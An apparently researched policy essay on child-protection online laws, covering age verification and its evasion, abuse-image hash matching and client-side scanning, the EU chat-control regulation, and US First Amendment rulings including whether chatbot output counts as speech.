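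Everyone in that panel was an adult, so the 10 lost hours were lawful viewing that the laws were not meant to prevent. In the 30 hours on VPNs, adults were taking extra steps to see material they were entitled to see. Brown and colleagues argue that the behaviour of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to that of teenagers. It may be for a determined 17-year-old, but it is a poor guide to the behaviour of an 11-year-old who comes across pornography by accident.

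British evidence on children is more encouraging. By June 2026, all ten most popular pornography sites and 64 of the top 100 checked ages, and another 10 of the top 100 blocked British visitors. Ofcom tracked the devices of children aged 8 to 14 and found that 7 percent visited a pornography site with age checks in a month. More than half of these children visited only pornography sites with checks, and they spent little time there. In a separate survey, 5 percent of 11- to 17-year-olds admitted using a VPN to reach content or features meant for older people, which is probably an underestimate. But 47 percent of the pornography sites that children visited had no age check, and the proportion of children who encountered some kind of harmful content online had not changed.

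There is less evidence about social media. Platforms were using inference models to comply with Australia's rule. In a letter to the government, the Ofcom official Oliver Griffiths (2026) doubted these models because there was no evidence yet that they could enforce a minimum age effectively while protecting privacy.

### Weak checks and stolen documents

Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026), in *X-rated Compliance Theater*, examined 154 pornography sites in France, Germany, Italy and Britain and tried to bypass their age checks. Cheap, widely available methods worked against many of the checks, including face scans and document checks that also required a selfie. Some weaknesses were in the checking software and others in how sites had connected to it.

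Regulators could reply that they want to stop casual access, as the designers of the British abuse-image filter did, and that a check can do this even if determined users can bypass it. Lavermicocca and colleagues accept this aim as reasonable but argue that a weak check still collects sensitive data from every adult who uses it. Of the official rules they compared, only the French and Italian ones require sites to offer a "double anonymity" option, in which no single company can connect a person's identity with the site they visited.

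Hackers have already stolen some of this data. In 2025 they broke into a company that handled customer support for Discord and obtained images of identity documents from about 70,000 users. Many had sent a document to appeal a decision about their age, so the victims included people whom an earlier check had misjudged. A rule against keeping data after a check may not help if staff need the document to decide an appeal. Lavermicocca and colleagues also list a 2024 breach at an age-verification company and the leak from Tea, an app on which women shared warnings about men. Tea had collected identity photographs to confirm that its users were women, so its leak shows the danger of storing such photographs more than a fault in age checks.

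Pornography and dating sites leaked large amounts of data long before these laws. The 2015 breach of Ashley Madison, a site for people seeking affairs, exposed about 36 million users. An age check can make such a leak worse by linking a proven identity to an account the owner might have opened under a false name.

### Did the first checks lead to the later ones?

Digital-rights groups had predicted that age checks would spread beyond pornography sites, as they now have in several countries. At the end of 2025 EFF repeated its warning that age verification "will not stop at adult content and social media", and pointed to bills, not yet law, that would require identity checks for skincare products in California and diet supplements in Washington.

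Governments reply that they chose each step in public and for a new reason. Britain held a consultation from March to May 2026 in which nine in ten parents supported a ban for under-16s. Ministers justified the ban as a response to grooming, addictive feeds and the pressure of likes, which age checks on pornography sites would not address. The Conservative opposition complained mainly that the government had to be pushed into it. This is a good reply to anyone who suspects a hidden plan, but it does not rebut Volokh's version of the slippery slope, in which each step can be an open choice that the previous step made more likely.

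The timing of laws in Australia and Utah shows that age checks did not simply spread from pornography sites to social media. Australia's government decided in 2023 not to force pornography sites to check ages, partly because it thought the technology was immature, and the country's social-media rule took effect three months before its codes on pornography. Utah adopted both kinds of law in the same month. The US Supreme Court upheld the Texas pornography law in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* only in June 2025, too late to have prompted the early social-media laws.

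Public attitudes to age checks do not seem to have changed much either. Lueks and colleagues cite a Pew survey from 2023 in which 71 percent of American adults favoured age checks for social media. A survey reported by Fortune (2026) put the figure at 74 percent, after three years of age-check laws for pornography sites. The pollsters were different, but a large shift would probably have shown. Support in principle is also a poor guide to what people will do themselves. In a British poll from 2025, only 37 percent were willing to prove their age to a social network.

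In Britain, though, the earlier checks clearly made the later ones easier. Parliament put the power to set a minimum age into the Online Safety Act itself, and the same regulator will apply it, using criteria it wrote for checks at 18. The government also reassures adults that a check they have already passed will count again, which officially acknowledges that the earlier checks save effort. Whatever the merits of the ban, it extends the 2023 act to more services and burdens more adults.

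Evasion also created pressure for more rules. After finding that children still reached pornography sites without checks, often through search engines, Ofcom asked what search engines, app stores and operating systems should do. The government plans to stop platforms from offering infinite feeds to people without accounts, because otherwise children could log out. The Liberal Democrats called the ban "riddled with loopholes" and complained that games such as Roblox had avoided age checks. Politicians who might have accepted having no rule now want one that works, like the people in Volokh's marijuana example.

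Germany shows that this pressure can take a long time to build. It has required strict age checks for pornography for more than 20 years but has mostly not extended them to ordinary services. Its recent reform for operating systems and app stores requires parental controls, which do not make adults identify themselves.

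## How scanning for abuse images moved towards private messages

Unlike age checks, scanning examines what people store and send. Companies first scanned files on their own servers. Since 2021, Apple and the European Commission have both proposed scanning on people's phones, which would make it possible to check even messages that the companies cannot read.

### Hash matching and classifiers

Hash matching means recognising a known image by comparing its digital fingerprint, or hash, with a list of hashes. Analysts at an organisation such as Britain's IWF or America's National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) confirm that a picture is CSAM. Software then turns the picture into a string of numbers, which companies receive instead of the picture itself. When a user uploads a file, the company calculates its hash in the same way and checks it against the list. If there is a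 match, an employee may look at the picture. American law does not require companies to search for CSAM, but they must report any apparent CSAM they find to NCMEC, which passes the report to the police.

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, shrinks a picture, converts it to black and white, and records as numbers how its brightness varies. A resized or slightly altered copy produces nearly the same numbers, whereas an ordinary hash changes completely if a single pixel changes. The software treats two pictures as a match if the difference between their numbers is below a set threshold. A looser threshold catches more altered copies, but also more lawful pictures that look similar.

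A classifier is software trained on examples to estimate whether a new picture shows abuse or whether a conversation looks like grooming. It can lead police to a child whose abuse nobody knew about, which a list of old pictures seldom can. But classification is much harder than hash matching, which only has to establish that a picture is the same as one a person has already judged. A classifier has to estimate someone's age, or tell a family's bath photo from a sexual one.

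Suppose a service handles a billion pictures a day and 1,000 of them are illegal. If hash matching wrongly flags one lawful picture in a billion, it produces about one false alarm a day. A classifier that wrongly flags one in 10,000 produces about 100,000 a day, or at least 100 for every illegal picture it finds. Employees can identify the false alarms, but only by looking at users' private photographs.

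Kashmir Hill described one such mistake in The New York Times in 2022. A father in San Francisco had photographed his toddler's groin for a doctor, and his phone automatically copied the pictures to Google's storage. Google's classifier flagged them, and the company closed his account and reported him. The police found that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore the account.

### From public uploads to private files

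AOL was already comparing email attachments with a list of fingerprints in the mid-2000s, several years before Facebook adopted PhotoDNA in 2011, so scanning did not spread neatly from public pages to private messages. Microsoft used PhotoDNA on its search engine and cloud storage. Many people did not learn that Google scanned Gmail until 2014, when a match led to the arrest of a man in Houston.

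This was an expansion into monitoring, although no statute ordered it and the companies were still looking for the same illegal material.

End-to-end encryption limits this scanning because it scrambles a message so that only the sender's and recipient's devices can read it, and the company's servers cannot compare its contents with a list. WhatsApp has encrypted all its messages this way since 2016, and Facebook Messenger began to do so by default in December 2023. Software can scan such messages only on the phone, before encryption or after decryption, which is called client-side scanning.

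### What scanning finds

NCMEC received 36.2 million reports in 2023 and 20.5 million in 2024, nearly all from companies. Part of the fall came from a new option to combine reports about the same incident. These totals are a poor measure of how many children were involved. Facebook studied what it had reported over two months in 2020 and found that copies of six videos made up more than half. Each copy still harms the child it shows, and a person who shares old pictures may also be abusing a child. Police around the world have used Interpol's database of abuse images to help identify more than 30,000 victims, though much of the material in it comes from investigations and seized computers.

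In *Immediate child protection online is essential but EPP continues fighting*, the centre-right EPP Group in the European Parliament argues for scanning. It says that up to 99 percent of reports have come from companies' voluntary searches, and that those reports set off four out of five criminal investigations. It also says that Europe missed up to 55,000 reports a day after its legal exemption for scanning lapsed in April 2026.

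The last figure, the EPP Group's 55,000 reports a day, seems to be some 15 times too high. It would mean 20 million reports a year, almost exactly NCMEC's worldwide total for 2024. The European Commission counted 1.3 million reports concerning the EU in 2023, or about 3,600 a day. That is still a lot, and an earlier lapse shows that scanning matters. When Facebook stopped scanning messages in Europe at the end of 2020, NCMEC's reports concerning the EU fell by 58 percent in 18 weeks.

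Germany's federal police received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged nearly half of them not criminal under German law. Some of those were presumably correct matches of pictures that are illegal in America but not in Germany. *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026) cites a German campaigner who says the Commission's own assessment of voluntary scanning reached no clear conclusion on whether the scanning is proportionate.

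### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check pictures before uploading them to iCloud, its storage service. The phone would compare each picture's fingerprint with those on a scrambled list and attach an encrypted result to the upload. Apple could not read any of the results until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at small copies of the matching pictures and, if they were CSAM, report the user to NCMEC.

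The threshold of 30 matches was meant to prevent false accusations. Apple assumed that at most one lawful picture in a million would match by mistake, so a library of 100,000 photographs would produce at most 0.1 false matches on average. If mistakes are independent, the chance of 30 in that library is below one in 10^60. Apple promised only that it would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. But the assumption of independence fails when someone causes false matches on purpose. Within two weeks, programmers had extracted the fingerprinting software from iPhones and made unrelated pictures that shared a fingerprint. Apple replied that the final version would be different and that a second check on its servers would catch such pictures.

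Critics worried more about the list of fingerprints than about the error rate. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer of Princeton University, who had built a similar system, warned that a company or government could swap in a list of any other material without users noticing. Apple said it would refuse demands to do this, and would use only fingerprints supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two countries. That rule could prevent a single organisation from adding other material, such as a political cartoon, but a legislature could still change it.

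In October 2021 a group of security researchers, including the cryptography pioneers Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, argued that client-side scanning amounts to bulk interception spread across everybody's devices. They also expected determined offenders to evade it by altering their pictures. In 2022 Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson of GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency, disagreed. They saw no reason why such scanning could not work safely in many situations if independent groups controlled the list of images to detect. The IWF defends the narrower practice of matching known images as effective, already in use and respectful of privacy.

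Apple postponed the plan after a month and dropped it in December 2022. It also began offering end-to-end encryption for most of iCloud, including photos. In a letter the following year, an Apple executive argued that scanning for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance, the same argument critics had made to Apple in 2021.

Apple kept a feature that detects nude pictures on children's phones, blurs them and warns the child. It sends no report to Apple or the police. Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, quotes a commenter who says this feature is meant to keep children from sending or receiving nudity, while the European plan is meant to catch adults who share CSAM.

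### The database of terrorist fingerprints

Companies were already using hash matching on other material when critics warned that Apple's list could change. In December 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed to share a database of fingerprints of terrorist pictures and videos. The next year they founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism, which now runs the database. At first it mainly covered groups on a United Nations sanctions list. The companies later added footage from attacks such as the one in Christchurch, and in 2021 they decided to include attackers' manifestos.

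Earlier in 2016, Farid had presented a tool for finding extremist material that built on his work on PhotoDNA, and he urged companies to adopt it. But YouTube had been matching fingerprints of copyrighted videos since 2007, two years before PhotoDNA existed, so the companies would probably have had the technology even without efforts to protect children. They did learn from NCMEC's list how competitors could share one.

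As with the British police list, context matters more for terrorist material than for abuse images. A video of an execution may be propaganda when one user posts it and evidence of a war crime when another does, but its fingerprint is the same in both cases.

Like the IWF's blocking list, the fingerprint lists of abuse images have stayed limited to that material. Outside reviewers who checked more than half a million entries on NCMEC's list confirmed 99.99 percent of them. Fingerprinting has spread to other content through separate lists. In 2021, for example, the British charity behind the schools project helped launch a service for adults whose intimate pictures have been shared without consent, in which victims create the fingerprints on their own devices. This record offers some reassurance about the people who run the original lists, but no reassurance about what a government could require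 the software to do.

### The European regulation

European law once banned the scanning of private messages almost by accident. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) recounts that a telecoms directive brought online messaging services under strict confidentiality rules in December 2020. A temporary exemption, which took effect in August 2021, allowed companies to continue scanning voluntarily for known abuse images, new abuse images and grooming.

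The permanent regulation the Commission proposed in May 2022 went much further. It would have let authorities order companies to scan, including on encrypted services, and critics named it "chat control". Parliament rejected the scanning of encrypted messages in 2023, and national governments gave it up in 2025 after years of argument (Rudl, 2026, *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen*).

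Some officials appear to have wanted to search for more than child abuse. Minutes published in 2023 by the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network, a group of journalists, show that Europol, the EU's police agency, told the Commission in 2022 that detection would help with other areas of crime, and that it wanted unfiltered access to the data. The Commission's official replied that the Commission had to be realistic, and the proposal remained limited to child sexual abuse. Under a provisional agreement described by the Council of the EU, a new EU Centre would handle reports and give Europol personal data only case by case, in response to justified requests.

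Meanwhile, in March 2026, Parliament voted 458 to 103 to extend the temporary exemption, with limits that governments would not accept. It then rejected the extension altogether, and the exemption expired on April 3. Governments revived the proposal through a second reading, a step the Council described in a note as unprecedented after such a rejection. Parliament added a clause excluding end-to-end encrypted messages. The exemption returned in July and runs until April 3, 2028.

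France accepted the exemption so that reporting could resume, but objected to the clause on encryption. In its statement in the Council of the EU's *Voting result* (2026), France regretted that negotiators had not dealt properly with "the challenges of data access". That phrase usually refers to police access in general, so France's objection seems to have been about more than abuse images.

In early December 2026, governments and Parliament still disagreed about the permanent regulation. Governments wanted to let companies scan unencrypted private messages indefinitely, and at least nine of them wanted this to cover new images and grooming as well as known images. Governments also wanted age checks to be compulsory on messaging services with a risk of grooming, while Parliament wanted them to be optional. Parliament wanted searches only for known images, aimed at particular users and approved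 by a judge. Its version would force companies to carry out these searches but affect far fewer people.

Governments also insisted that no less abuse material should be found under the new law than voluntary scanning finds now, according to Rudl's *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins* (2026). That standard is hard to meet with targeted searches, and it makes an exemption that legislators adopted for three years the baseline for judging its replacement.

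The Council's note from June excludes encrypted messages from the permanent regulation less clearly than press reports often suggest. It keeps encrypted services within the regulation but says that nothing in the regulation obliges companies to decrypt messages or weaken security. A company might still choose to scan on its customers' phones, which is known as client-side scanning. Reuter (2026), in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*, reports that Ireland, then chairing the governments' side, had proposed dropping the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that dropping it could permit client-side scanning.

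The day before ambassadors met on December 2, Breyer (2026) reported in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 security and privacy researchers had urged the EU to abandon indiscriminate scanning. Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, has campaigned against the regulation for years. Negotiators scheduled a meeting for December 8 that they hoped would be the last. Without a deal, companies can continue to scan unencrypted messages voluntarily under the exemption until April 2028.

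## How American courts have limited and allowed child-protection laws

In Europe, legislators will mostly decide how far companies may scan private messages. American judges have had more say over child-protection laws, because the First Amendment protects freedom of speech and federal courts can block laws that violate it. From 1997 to 2011 the Supreme Court ruled against most of the child-protection laws that reached it, but in 2025 it upheld age checks for pornography sites. In 2026 appeals courts rejected challenges to social media laws in Ohio and Georgia, and let Texas enforce a law on app stores while the case against it continued.

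### Strict and intermediate scrutiny

A judge first asks whether a law is content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently because of its subject or message. If so, the law usually faces strict scrutiny, and the government must prove that it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. A content-neutral law faces intermediate scrutiny, so it must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and may not "burden substantially more speech than is necessary", as the Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) explains. A few categories of speech, including obscenity and sexual images of real children, have no constitutional protection. In *Ginsberg v. New York*, a 1968 case about magazines, the Supreme Court also let states ban the sale to minors of sexual material that is obscene for their age, even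 if adults may buy it.

The choice of test has decided many child-protection cases. Suppose a state requires identity documents at every pornography site, although filters on children's devices would protect just as many children without burdening adults. The state should lose under strict scrutiny because filters are less restrictive, but it can win under intermediate scrutiny, which does not require the least restrictive means.

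### The Supreme Court from 1997 to 2011

The Communications Decency Act was the first of these laws to fail in court. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down its bans on sending minors indecent messages and on displaying "patently offensive" messages where minors could see them. Speakers online could not tell who was reading, so the bans suppressed speech between adults, as Biden and the Justice Department had warned. The act offered a defence to anyone who checked ages, but the Court found that the available checks were unworkable for many speakers and did not reliably keep children out.

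Congress tried again in 1998 with the Child Online Protection Act, which covered only commercial web publishers and only material harmful to minors. In 2004 the Supreme Court kept the law blocked by five votes to four, because filters seemed less restrictive and probably more effective. One witness had estimated that 40 percent of the material came from abroad. Filters could block that material, but American prosecutors could not reach its publishers.

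The case then went back for trial. To defend a law that had never taken effect, the Justice Department demanded records from the main search engines, including what ordinary people had searched for. Google resisted, and in March 2006 a judge ordered it to hand over 50,000 web addresses but no searches. The trial judge struck the act down in 2007, an appeals court agreed in 2008, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case again in January 2009. The government could make a stronger argument today, because Przybylski and Nash's British survey later found no sign that home filters kept teenagers from seeing sexual images.

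In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a 1996 ban on any picture that "appears to be" of a minor in a sexual situation, including computer-generated images made without a real child. The government argued that abusers could use such pictures to seduce children, and that prosecutors would struggle to prove that real images were real. The Court held that child pornography is banned because making it harms a child, and that making a virtual image does not involve that harm. The act also covered otherwise lawful works, such as a picture in a psychology manual or a film about the horrors of sexual abuse. Congress passed a narrower law in 2003, aimed mainly at images indistinguishable from those of a real child and at obscene drawings.

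In *United States v. American Library Association* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the Children's Internet Protection Act, which made filters a condition of federal funding for libraries. The six justices who voted to uphold it did not agree on a single opinion. Four reasoned that Congress may set conditions on its own money, that librarians already choose what to stock, and that an adult who finds a page wrongly blocked can ask a librarian to unblock it. The other two supplied the deciding votes partly because they expected unblocking to be quick and easy. In 2010, however, Washington State's highest court ruled for a library system that refused to switch off its filters when adults asked and unblocked only pages it considered wrongly classified.

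California banned the sale and rental of violent video games to minors in 2005. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2 in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), because America has a tradition of restricting children's access to sexual material but not to violent material. California admitted it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm. Justice Antonin Scalia warned that the state's argument could justify requiring children to get parental permission to attend a political rally or church, according to the National Law Review's *How a Texas App Store Case Could Reshape Child Safety Laws* (2026).

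Only four other justices joined Scalia's opinion, however, and three of those who did not were still on the Court in 2025. Samuel Alito and Chief Justice John Roberts agreed with the result but thought a better-drafted law might be constitutional. Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that nobody has a right to speak to children without going through their parents.

### What *Paxton* changed

Texas passed a law in 2023 requiring age verification on commercial sites where more than a third of the content is sexual material harmful to minors. The Supreme Court upheld it by six votes to three in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025). Justice Thomas, writing for the majority, reasoned that states may keep such material from children, and that the power to restrict something includes the ordinary means of enforcing the restriction. A state that bans the sale of alcohol to minors, for example,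 may require shops to check identification. Because adults have no right to avoid proving their age, he concluded that the law only incidentally burdened their right to see the material. He therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, which the law survived because it relied on established methods of checking age.

The Court had applied strict scrutiny in the two earlier internet cases, so the majority had to explain why it was not doing so here. It said that those laws had effectively banned material that adults were entitled to see. They had also made age checks a defence, so a publisher risked prosecution and then had to prove that it had checked. Under the Texas law, the state has to prove that the publisher did not check. This difference matters to publishers but hardly to adult visitors, who show the same identification either way.

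In dissent, Justice Elena Kagan argued that a law that makes speech harder for adults to see because of its content must face strict scrutiny, as four earlier decisions had required. She thought Texas might still win if it had no less restrictive way to protect children. She also rejected the comparison with a shop, because a website can record who visited and what they watched.

Strict scrutiny, the test Kagan favored, would have mattered even if the Texas law had passed it. A state would have to explain why it accepts photographs of passports when a cryptographic proof could confirm a visitor's age without revealing a name. Under *Paxton*, a state can usually let the website choose between these methods.

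### Social media laws in the lower courts

For several years trial judges blocked nearly every state law that restricted minors' use of social media. At least 16 states had such laws by October 2025, and all but one of the trial courts that had considered them found them probably unconstitutional, according to a Harvard Law Review note, *Content Neutrality for Kids*. Many judges based their rulings on the laws' exemptions. Georgia's law, for example, exempted services devoted to news, sports and online games, and the trial judge called these exemptions the law's "primary downfall" because they made it content-based.

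A law that exempts news and sports sites burdens fewer people than one that covers every site with a certain technical feature, but it is more likely to face strict scrutiny. A rule meant to protect speech may therefore push legislatures towards laws that cover more services. *Content Neutrality for Kids* advises states to avoid content-based exemptions and to target harmful features. Florida did roughly this with a law that bars children under 14 from having accounts on platforms with features such as infinite scroll, and requires parental consent at 14 and 15. In November 2025 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, applied intermediate scrutiny and let Florida enforce the law while the case continued.

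The first full appeal decision in favour of a state concerned an Ohio law from 2023. The law requires social media sites likely to attract children to get a parent's consent before making a contract with a child under 16, including the terms of service for an account. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and a trial judge blocked the law. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit reversed that decision by two votes to one, but the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason.

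In *NetChoice, LLC v. Yost* (2026), Judge Eric Clay of the Sixth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to Ohio's parental-consent law and found that it passed, which is rare. He distinguished *Brown* on the grounds that Ohio was not choosing which ideas children could see and had stronger evidence of harm. Ohio relied partly on the Surgeon General, who had linked social media to depression and poor body image. Judge Kevin Ritz objected in dissent that a parent consents only once, after which the child can scroll all night, and that a site might have to accept consent from anyone who phoned and claimed to be a parent.

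Calvert (2026), in *Flawed Appellate Decision Upholding an Online Parental-Consent Mandate Merits Reversal*, objects that Clay accepted a "potentially significant connection" where *Brown* had demanded direct causation. Masnick (2026), on the technology blog Techdirt, accuses the court of falling for a moral panic and ignoring evidence that the issue is more complicated. Masnick's criticism is partly unfair, because Clay acknowledged that much of the evidence showed only correlation and that social media benefits some young people. But Clay still upheld the law, even though a similar weakness in the evidence had counted heavily against California in *Brown*.

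Alice Batchelder, the other judge who sided with Ohio, relied on a procedural rule that may affect many more cases. NetChoice had brought a facial challenge, which asks a court to strike down a whole law instead of excusing one company from it. The challenger has to show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court required courts to examine the full range of applications before deciding. If a law covers 300 services and the challenger describes nine of them, winning on all nine would account for only 3 percent of the services covered.

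NetChoice lost in Georgia for this reason in October 2026. It had named nine companies that the law covered, but the Eleventh Circuit said it had not fully listed even its own affected members, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law* (2026). Ritz had answered this argument in the Ohio case. He wrote that a court does not need details of each site, because every site that Ohio's law covers has the same duty to turn away children without consent.

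Neither Batchelder nor the Eleventh Circuit decided that these laws are constitutional. A company could still challenge them as they apply to its service, but that takes time, and a small forum may not be able to afford it. MediaPost's *NetChoice To SCOTUS* (2026) reported that in October 2026 NetChoice was preparing to take the Ohio case to the Supreme Court. In August 2025, the justices had let Mississippi enforce a similar law during an appeal. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with that order but wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

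### The Texas app-store law

The Texas law on app stores is much broader. It requires stores to verify every user's age and to get a parent's consent before anyone under 18 downloads almost any app. The only exceptions are for certain emergency services and college-entrance tests, so a 17-year-old needs permission to download a newspaper or library app (NPR, *Supreme Court lets Texas restrict minors' access to app stores*, 2026). On December 23, 2025, nine days before the law was due to take effect, Judge Robert Pitman blocked it and compared it to making bookshops check every customer's age at the door.

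The Fifth Circuit lifted the block in June 2026. In *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton*, it held that the law probably regulates commercial speech at most. The court reasoned that an app listing proposes a transaction even if the app is free, because the user provides personal data in exchange. Courts apply only intermediate scrutiny to commercial speech, and the Fifth Circuit found that requiring age checks and consent was a "reasonable fit" with protecting children's safety and privacy.

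This reasoning is hard to reconcile with *Brown*, which the order never mentions. California's law also regulated a commercial transaction, the sale or rental of video games, but the Supreme Court still applied strict scrutiny because the games were protected speech. If selling speech through a shop were enough to lower the standard, a state could presumably require parental consent for every book a teenager buys.

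On July 6 the plaintiffs failed to persuade the Supreme Court to block the law again. The Associated Press's *Supreme Court won't block Texas from enforcing law requiring age verification* (2026) reported that Justice Alito had denied their requests in two one-sentence orders. NPR called the refusal a tentative signal in favour of the law, but if Alito acted alone, the orders are almost no evidence of the other eight justices' views. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group and one of the plaintiffs, expected an expedited hearing in the lower courts that August.

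Masnick sees these decisions as the spread of *Paxton* beyond pornography, an example of the legal-precedent slope that Volokh described. The evidence for this is mixed. The Fifth Circuit cited *Paxton* for the wording of the test and the principle that a law need not tackle every part of a problem at once, but it chose intermediate scrutiny based on much older cases about advertising. Clay applied strict scrutiny in the Ohio case, so he did not need *Paxton*'s lower standard, and the Georgia decision was based on *Moody*. These states might well have won without *Paxton*.

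### Design features and harmful content

States have done better in court when they regulated how a platform works than when they regulated what it shows. In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of the challenged provisions of a California law that restricts personalised feeds and similar features for minors. In Arkansas, a trial judge found that a ban on addictive designs was probably constitutional as applied to infinite scroll, because users could still reach the same speech by clicking a button to load more posts. But the judge treated the like and share buttons as a form of expression.

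Laws that require platforms to suppress harmful material have mostly failed in court. Texas required platforms to filter out content that "promotes, glorifies, or facilitates" self-harm, drug abuse or bullying. A trial judge blocked the requirement, calling it "as content based as it gets". A Fifth Circuit panel upheld that decision on the ground that federal law overrides the requirement, but the full court has agreed to rehear the case, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Will Review Texas Content-Filtering Law Ruling*.

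Arkansas tried to avoid this problem by penalising results. Its law covered any design that a platform should have known would cause a user to develop an eating disorder or attempt suicide. The trial judge held that platforms would have to suppress speech that was harmless to most people because it might hurt "particularly susceptible users". California's children's design code forbade using a child's data in ways "materially detrimental" to the child's well-being, which the Ninth Circuit found too vague for companies to know what they could do.

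### Whether a chatbot's answers are speech

Any duty to stop a chatbot from discussing self-harm could raise the same objection, but only if the chatbot's answers count as speech under the First Amendment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the Constitution protected the conversations. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case, writing that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that stage. She also let the mother argue that the app was a defective product.

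Conway left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, though the press often reported that she had ruled it unprotected. She also accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision.

Users' right to receive information is probably the strongest argument for protection, because it does not require a machine to have rights or opinions. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a restriction on mail containing foreign communist propaganda because it violated the rights of Americans who wanted to read the material, even though the foreign governments that sent it had no First Amendment rights. A teenager's question about contraception likewise has the same value whether a book or a language model answers it.

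The argument against First Amendment protection for a chatbot's output is that nobody at the company chose the words. *Moody* protects a platform's decisions about which posts to show because they express editorial judgment, but the Court left open whether the same protection applies when an algorithm only responds to users' behaviour. Trial judges have since disagreed. One found that feeds based on predictions of what would keep people engaged did not express anything. The Congressional Research Service notes that another held that the First Amendment covers a mixture of human discretion and artificial intelligence. A chatbot arguably involves more human judgment than an engagement-based feed, because its developers write rules about its tone, opinions and the requests it should refuse.

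Even if the First Amendment fully protected what chatbots say, judges could still uphold a rule that requires an app to disclose that it is a machine, or one that limits nighttime reminders to children. A ban on particular subjects would be much harder to defend.

### How well the courts have worked as a brake

| Law | Passed | Result in court | How long it operated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communications Decency Act (indecency provisions) | February 1996 | Struck down June 1997 | About a week |
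| Child Pornography Prevention Act (virtual images) | September 1996 | Struck down April 2002 | More than five years in most states |
| Child Online Protection Act | October 1998 | Blocked November 1998; case ended January 2009 | Never |
| Children's Internet Protection Act (libraries) | December 2000 | Upheld June 2003 | Still in force |
| California video-game law | October 2005 | Struck down June 2011 | Never |
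| Texas pornography law | June 2023 | Upheld June 2025 | Since September 2023 |
| Ohio social media law | July 2023 | Block reversed June 2026 | Blocked for 29 months |
| Georgia social media law | April 2024 | Block reversed October 2026 | Blocked for nearly 16 months |
| Texas app-store law | May 2025 | Block lifted June 2026 | Blocked for about five months |

Courts limited these laws most effectively when a trial judge blocked a law before anyone had to obey it. Of the four laws that were eventually struck down, three hardly took effect, even though one of the cases lasted ten years. The fourth, the ban on virtual images, remained enforceable in most of the country while the case was pending. Since 2025, challengers have been losing these early blocks. If an appeals court lifts a block within months, companies have to build age checks before anyone knows whether the law is valid, and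 they may keep the checks even if the law is struck down.

Defeats in court also made laws narrower. After *Reno*, Congress stopped covering non-commercial speakers and replaced "indecent" with a more limited definition. After the virtual-image case, it focused on pictures that look real. Judges could do little about changes that companies made by themselves. Craigslist closed its American personal ads in 2018, five years before a federal appeals court upheld FOSTA, the sex-trafficking law, and read it narrowly enough to exclude general advocacy for sex workers.

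A court also needs somebody to bring the case. Masnick recalls that most of the internet industry stayed out of *Paxton* because it did not want to defend pornography sites. In the Ohio case, Clay and Batchelder argued that NetChoice could not speak for its members' young users because its members profit from those users' attention. That concern is reasonable, but few young users can pay for a constitutional lawsuit themselves.

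Opponents of child-protection laws have weaker legal protection outside the United States. The European Convention on Human Rights allows restrictions on speech if they have a clear legal basis and are necessary and proportionate, and judges give governments more latitude than they would get under American strict scrutiny. But European courts do sometimes rule against governments. In 2020 France's Constitutional Council struck down a rule that gave websites one hour to remove abuse images or terrorist material after an official demand, because a site would have had no time to get a judge's opinion. In 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated the right to privacy by requiring Telegram to make encrypted messages readable, a precedent that opponents of scanning on phones could use against an EU government.

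British judges cannot strike down an act of Parliament. They can only declare that it conflicts with human rights and leave Parliament to decide what to do. Australia's constitution contains no general right to free speech, only an implied freedom of political communication. Reddit had to rely on that freedom when it challenged the country's minimum age for social media in December 2025.

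## Laws against AI-generated abuse images and sexual deepfakes

The earliest child-protection laws on generative AI target AI-generated sexual images of children and sexual deepfakes, and hardly anyone defends either. Sexual deepfakes are realistic fake sexual pictures or videos of real people, often made with "nudify" apps that turn an ordinary photograph into a nude. Banning such material need not burden lawful users, but some of the new laws also place duties on platforms and software that millions of people use lawfully.

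### What the figures count

Analysts at the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found 4,586 realistic AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in 2025, about 1 percent of all the abuse images they recorded that year, according to the IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*. They found another 6,310 in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026).

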